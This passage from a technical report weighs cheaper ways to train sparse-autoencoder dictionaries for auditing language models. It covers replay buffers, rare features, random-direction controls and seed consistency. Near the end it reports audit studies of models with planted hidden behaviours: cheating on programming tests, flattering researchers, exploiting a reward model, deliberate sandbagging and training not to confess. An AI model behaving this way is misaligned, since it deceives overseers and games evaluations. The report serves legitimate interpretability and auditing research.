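For a Llama dictionary of 16,384 latents at layer 16, generating activations takes 7 GFLOP per token and training the dictionary on them takes 0.8. Making 64 passes over stored activations reduces compute per training example by a factor of 7.8 / (7/64 + 0.8), or about 8.6. On the GPU from the earlier examples, training on 1.28 billion examples would take about 50 minutes instead of seven hours. The saving is much smaller for most other jobs, as shown in the next table, which gives compute in GFLOP per training example.

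| Job on Llama-3.1 8B | Streaming | Replay | Ratio | Disk space for replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, width 16,384 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 153 GiB |
| Layer 16, width 131,072 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 TiB |
| All 32 layers, width 16,384 | 40 | 26 | 1.5 | 4.8 TiB |
| All 32 layers, width 131,072 | 220 | 208 | 1.1 | 38 TiB |

Sparse kernels make replay more useful because they speed up training but not activation generation. If they reached their theoretical limit, the ratio in the second row would rise from 1.8 to about 4.

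The formula leaves out the time spent reading from disk, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure total running times. This may not be a problem for the narrow dictionary, since 153 GiB fits into the memory of a large server and the program would then read the disk only once.

A small buffer is also quick to replace when the model changes. Generating 20 million activations from a new version of Llama would take about six minutes, compared with more than six hours for 1.28 billion.

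### Rare features that never enter the buffer

Replay gives the dictionary more practice on the features in the buffer, but it cannot teach a feature that is not there. If activations were independent samples, a feature that occurs with probability p would be missing from a buffer of U activations with probability

$$(1 - p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$$

| Feature occurs once in | Missing from 20 million | Missing from 160 million | Missing from 1.28 billion |
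|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | almost never | almost never | almost never |
| 10 million tokens | 14% | almost never | almost never |
| 100 million tokens | 82% | 20% | almost never |
| 1 billion tokens | 98% | 85% | 28% |

Streaming might not help much with the feature in the third row either. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about 13 times in 1.28 billion, which is probably too few for a dictionary to learn it. Replay is more likely to harm the learning of somewhat more common features. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, a fresh stream would contain about 1,280 different examples, while a buffer of 20 million tokens would contain about 20, each shown 64 times. A latent might then learn the details of those 20 passages, such as a shared topic or format, and miss the feature elsewhere.

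Real features also cluster, which makes the table too optimistic. Suppose a feature appears on one token in a million on average, but 50 times in every passage that contains it. Such a passage then occurs only once every 50 million tokens on average, so a buffer of 20 million tokens would miss the feature 67% of the time. Without clustering, it would almost never miss it.

Explained variance would not reveal the gap, because missing features this rare changes it by far less than the 0.005 tolerance.

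Koriagin and colleagues also ran SAEBench on 24 of the dictionaries with a budget of 640 million. Sparse probing hardly changed with buffer size. Automated interpretability scores were always high, but they came close to their best only with two to four times as many unique activations as the recommended buffer holds. Feature absorption did not track explained variance, and at widths of 32,000 and 64,000 it tended to get worse as the buffer grew. More varied text may give specific latents more chances to form and fire in place of general ones, but they ran each setting only once, so the trend could also be partly chance.

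None of these tests measured whether replay preserves rare features, which an audit may depend on. The experiments show only that it preserves average reconstruction and common concepts.

### Building a buffer for an audit

A team could lower the risk and keep most of the savings. The suggestions below follow from the arithmetic, but Koriagin and colleagues did not test any of them.

One option is to store a few tokens from each of many passages instead of every token from a few passages. If the model reads 200 million tokens and the program saves a random tenth of the activations, the buffer still takes 153 GiB. In the clustering example, the chance of missing the feature falls from 67% to about 2%. Running the language model takes ten times as much computation, but for the narrow Llama dictionary the total is still about a quarter of the total for streaming.

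Another option is to replace part of the buffer during training. If the program swaps 5% of a buffer of 20 million activations for new ones after each of the first 63 passes, the dictionary trains on 83 million unique activations without using more disk space. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would then almost never be missing from the training data, compared with 14% of the time with a fixed buffer. This takes about a sixth of the compute of streaming, but the language model has to stay available throughout the run. Koriagin and colleagues list a similar idea, adaptive refreshing of the buffer, as future work.

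For an audit, adding relevant text is probably the most useful change. This text could include conversations with the model being audited, transcripts of agents at work, and passages about concealment, sabotage or evaluation. If a feature occurs once per 10,000 tokens in such text, adding 2 million activations would supply about 200 examples of it and take about 35 seconds of GPU time and 15 GiB of disk space.

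Researchers have previously chosen training text to suit a dictionary's purpose. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their dictionaries for chat models on those models' own replies to users' prompts, and specialised dictionaries for subjects such as physics learned more of the rare concepts in their field. Neither example shows that a small share of audit text in a replay buffer would have the same effect.

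The added text would make up 9% of the buffer, so some latents that would have represented ordinary text may represent the format of the transcripts instead. The added text would also help only with behaviour that the team has thought to include. Because the dictionary would train on every stored passage at least 58 times, the team should keep some audit transcripts out of the buffer to check whether latents still fire on unseen examples.

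## Checking that a cheaper dictionary still serves an audit

A team that has cut its training compute needs to know whether an auditor could still find what they would find with a dictionary trained on the full compute budget. The usual scores are weak evidence of this, because dictionaries with large random parts score nearly as well as fully trained ones. It is safer to train both dictionaries at a single layer and compare them on the kinds of latents an audit depends on.

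### Dictionaries made partly of random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary dictionaries on 500 million tokens and compared them with three deliberately handicapped kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's direction is random and never changes, so only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent detects a random pattern, and training adjusts only its firing threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.
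- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can turn by at most 37 degrees.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents per token. Each cell lists the result for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then for layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each probe uses one latent, and guessing would score 50%. RAVEL is the test of changing one fact at a time.

| Dictionary | Explained variance (%) | One-latent probing (%) | RAVEL |
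|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2 / 80.5 | 72.1 / 76.6 | 0.72 / 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5 / 69.9 | 65.9 / 75.2 | 0.73 / 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0 / 42.6 | 69.2 / 68.9 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5 / 42.4 | 63.8 / 71.3 | 0.64 / 0.49 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained Gemma dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

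Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the frozen dictionaries match trained ones. Across three random seeds, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better on probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20. With only three seeds, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the dictionaries are equally good.

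The soft-frozen dictionary is also only partly random. Each latent's direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially at right angles to it, and the encoder can learn freely. But a stricter limit of 18 degrees, which caps that similarity at about 0.31, lowered the Gemma probing score only from 65.9% to 63.7% and RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68. These two tests therefore don't require directions that match the model's features.

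A short training run can produce a dictionary that has a good reconstruction score but has learned few directions. After 5% of training, or about 25 million tokens, a JumpReLU dictionary already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. To check for this, a team only has to save the starting weights and measure how far each direction has turned.

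Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times more frequent than others. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

This result does not justify choosing TopK. On Gemma, frozen TopK and frozen BatchTopK dictionaries came about equally close to their trained versions. Results on artificial data also depend heavily on the setting. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) tested 16 settings. When all features were equally frequent, TopK directions had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones with about 3,000 features, but only 0.18 with about 12,000. Recovery also fell sharply as feature frequencies became more unequal, so both studies give reason to test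 rare features separately.

### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained TopK dictionaries on the activations. At the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, written explanations of the dictionary features predicted their firing about as well for the random model as for the trained one. The gap was wider at the smallest size.

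This is probably because a random network still gives the word "pig" a similar activation each time it occurs. A latent can detect that activation, so "the word pig" is an accurate label even though the network has learned nothing about pigs. In a control that supports this explanation, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance.

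They found a simple measure that does separate the two kinds of model. For the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, let $p_t$ be the share of its total firing strength that falls on token t. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "pig" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer as latents came to represent more than single words, but in random models it stayed low.

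A latent for concealment should fire on many different words. If the latents in a cheaper dictionary have much lower entropy over the words they fire on than those in a full dictionary at the same layer, the cheaper dictionary has probably learned mostly to detect particular words. High entropy alone is weak evidence that a dictionary has learned concepts, because the latents in the control had high entropy too.

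### How much two full dictionaries differ

A dictionary trained with fewer resources should not be expected to contain every latent in a full one, because a second full dictionary would not either. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents were shared between two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B. They paired latents across the dictionaries to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

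By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. When nine seeds were compared, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in the other eight, and the latents that fired least often were the most likely to be missing from the others. Many unshared latents were still informative. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well when it would fire.

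Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with greater width or a higher k. Shorter training is therefore likely to produce less stable latents. A higher k helps prevent mixed features, but it may also make latents less stable.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that dictionaries can be much more consistent than this. They pair up latents in a similar way but report the average similarity, which was about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language model activations. The two findings are compatible, because the average can be high even when many latents match poorly. For example, if 70% of latents matched with a similarity of 0.97 and the other 30% with 0.40, the average would be 0.80, but nearly a third of the latents would have no close counterpart.

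Matching directions may not be enough for an auditor, who looks at which latents fire. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two autoencoders can have the same directions and reconstruct equally accurately, yet fire different latents on the same activation. It proposes a modified TopK autoencoder that is more stable both in its directions and in which latents fire.

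Choi and colleagues drop the encoder and solve a small optimisation problem for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, directions were 17.6% more consistent and firing strengths 35.9% more consistent than the average of six autoencoder designs. The method is an unlikely choice for a team trying to save compute, because it gives up the single encoder pass that makes autoencoders efficient to train and use.

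Their results on artificial data still give a good reason to compare seeds. In settings where different seeds agreed more, the dictionaries also recovered more of the ground truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for firing strengths. But agreement means little if the dictionaries began with the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from one seed, which could make dictionaries at neighbouring layers look more alike than they are. A dictionary fine-tuned from an old one has the same problem.

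### A test at one layer

The following test combines these checks, but no one has validated the whole procedure. The costs are for a dictionary with 131,072 latents, trained on a billion tokens at layer 16 of Llama-3.1 8B.

| Step | What it catches | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a full dictionary | Nothing alone, but every later step needs it | 9 hours |
| Train another from a different seed | Differences that are only chance | 4.5 hours |
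| Train a soft-frozen control | Scores that nearly random directions can reach | 4.5 hours |
| Match L0 and compare reconstruction | A poor overall fit | Under a minute |
| Probe single latents | Concepts scattered over several latents | 8 minutes |
| Look for rare concepts | Features lost to short training, replay or a narrow width | 4 minutes |
| Audit models with planted behaviours | Losses that no general score measures | 2 hours, plus the auditing agent |

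The test takes about 20 GPU-hours, or $60 at the assumed rental price, plus the time to train the cheap dictionary from about three seeds. The second and third dictionaries add only 4.5 hours each because all three can train on the same stream of activations. Dictionaries at every layer would cost about $460.

The full dictionary should use fresh activations and the width and k that the team would choose if compute were not a constraint. The best layer to train it on is the one where probes for known concerns work best. The cheaper dictionary should differ from the full one only in the cost-saving technique being tested. If the team also changes the text or k, it won't know which change caused a difference.

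**The control.** Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions. On Llama, the soft-frozen one had the best scores of the three on every measure in the table, so it is the most useful if the team can afford only one. The team can then calculate how much of the full dictionary's real advantage the cheap one keeps:

$$\text{advantage kept} = \frac{S_{\text{cheap}} - S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{control}}}$$

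Here S is the score on any one test. In the Llama results, the full dictionary scored 76.6% on one-latent probing and the control scored 75.2%. A dictionary trained with less compute that scored 75.9% would keep 99% of the full dictionary's score but only half of its advantage over the control. Scores varied by about 4 percentage points between seeds, so this probe could not reliably detect any loss at that layer. Explained variance could detect one, because the full dictionary and the control differed by 10.6 points and the variation between seeds was at most 0.1 points.

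The two dictionaries need to be compared at equal L0, because a dictionary that fires more latents usually reconstructs better for that reason alone. With BatchTopK, the team can adjust the firing threshold until both dictionaries have the same L0 on the same text. In the earlier Mistral comparison, the base model's dictionary had the higher L0 on the chat model, so the gap in explained variance probably understated how much worse that dictionary fitted.

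Probes on single latents can catch the scattering that may follow fine-tuning, while probes on the whole dictionary miss it. The best choice is the 113-dataset version, which Chanin found most reliable, and the team should leave out the two causal tests he advises against. The eight-minute figure in the table is for 35 tasks, each with 5,000 passages of 128 tokens, so the 113-dataset version would take about three times as long.

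The team should also compare the directions of the latents across dictionaries. Exact pairing is slow for 131,072 latents, but Paulo and Belrose got almost the same overlap by taking each latent's closest match, which takes about a second on a GPU. If two full dictionaries share 30% of their latents and the cheaper one shares 28% with each, the cheaper method has probably done little harm, but if it shares only 15%, something is wrong. The team should calculate the overlap separately for latents that rarely fire, because high overlap among frequent ones could hide a loss.

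The team could list 200 rare, specific concepts, such as an unusual legal term or a particular way of tampering with a log file, and collect 100 short passages for each. It would use half of each concept's passages to choose the best latent and the other half to test it. A dictionary captures the concept if that latent fires on most of the unseen passages and almost never in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The test needs unseen passages because, with 131,072 latents to choose from, one will often fit a few passages by luck.

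Suppose the full dictionary alone finds b of these concepts and the cheap one alone finds c. A standard test for paired results uses

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. With b = 30 and c = 10, z is 3.2, which is good evidence of a loss. With b = 6 and c = 4, z is only 0.6. The same calculation for the two full dictionaries shows how much b and c vary between seeds. Even if the cheaper dictionary finds all 150 concepts that the full one finds, the true loss among similar concepts could still be about 2%.

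In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and smaller models based on Qwen 3 14B. A team can use these models for its test or plant behaviours in its own model. One of the *AuditBench* recipes fine-tunes the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which show the behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B this way would take about 12 minutes per model if the conversations average 1,000 tokens. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues then trained their models not to confess, which a realistic test also needs.

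The comparison that needs the fewest resources is to rank latents by how much more they fire when the model shows the behaviour and record where the relevant one appears, as Wu and Che did. A blind audit by an AI agent is more realistic but much less precise. With ten planted models and 16 runs on each, differences in success rate of less than about 11 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. Comparing the cheaper dictionary, the full one and no dictionary would take 480 runs, in which the agent would write about 12 million tokens.

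To test the reuse of an old dictionary, the team also has to train a full dictionary on each planted model, at about $28 each. Otherwise, both dictionaries would be out of date and the team could not tell what was lost by reusing the old one.

### What dictionaries have contributed to audits

In AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator, questioning each model and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

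This result is discouraging, but it doesn't show whether the weakness lies in SAEs or in the shortcuts. Sheshadri and colleagues used one dictionary, which Goodfire had published for layer 50 of 80 in the original Llama model. They applied it, with its original labels, to fine-tuned models. The agent received latents from 50 fixed, general prompts and could not encode prompts of its own. Latents related to one hidden behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, were unlikely to fire on those prompts.

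A fairer test of the method would use a dictionary adapted to each model. Fine-tuning the dictionary on 25 million tokens from each of the 56 models would take about 90 GPU-hours, or $270, mostly for running the language models. Letting the agent choose which text to encode would cost less and might help more.

Even with these shortcuts, SAEs helped the agent substantially in one case. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With one such model, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and in 8 of 16 with them. The latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, and other tools did better on it.

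In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the dictionary. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems was active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A full dictionary might not have helped. A team comparing two dictionaries should therefore record whether a relevant latent appeared, separately from whether the auditor found the behaviour.

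AuditBench did not compare a cheaper dictionary with a full one. Wu and Che came closer when they compared the small dictionary trained on their atlas's errors with one trained from scratch, but they did not do so in a blind audit where investigators used each dictionary in turn.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them its objective. Three teams found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour and searches of the training data, so the result does not show that SAEs were necessary.

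*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence. The auditors in its game had to find models that deliberately did badly on tests. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models these were. SAEs showed promise, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the auditors would have won with them.

Tools that describe activations in words are now strong competitors to dictionaries. In AuditBench, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, identified a model's scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs and beat ordinary chat access on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But the three most successful tools overall only prompted the model, without reading its activations.
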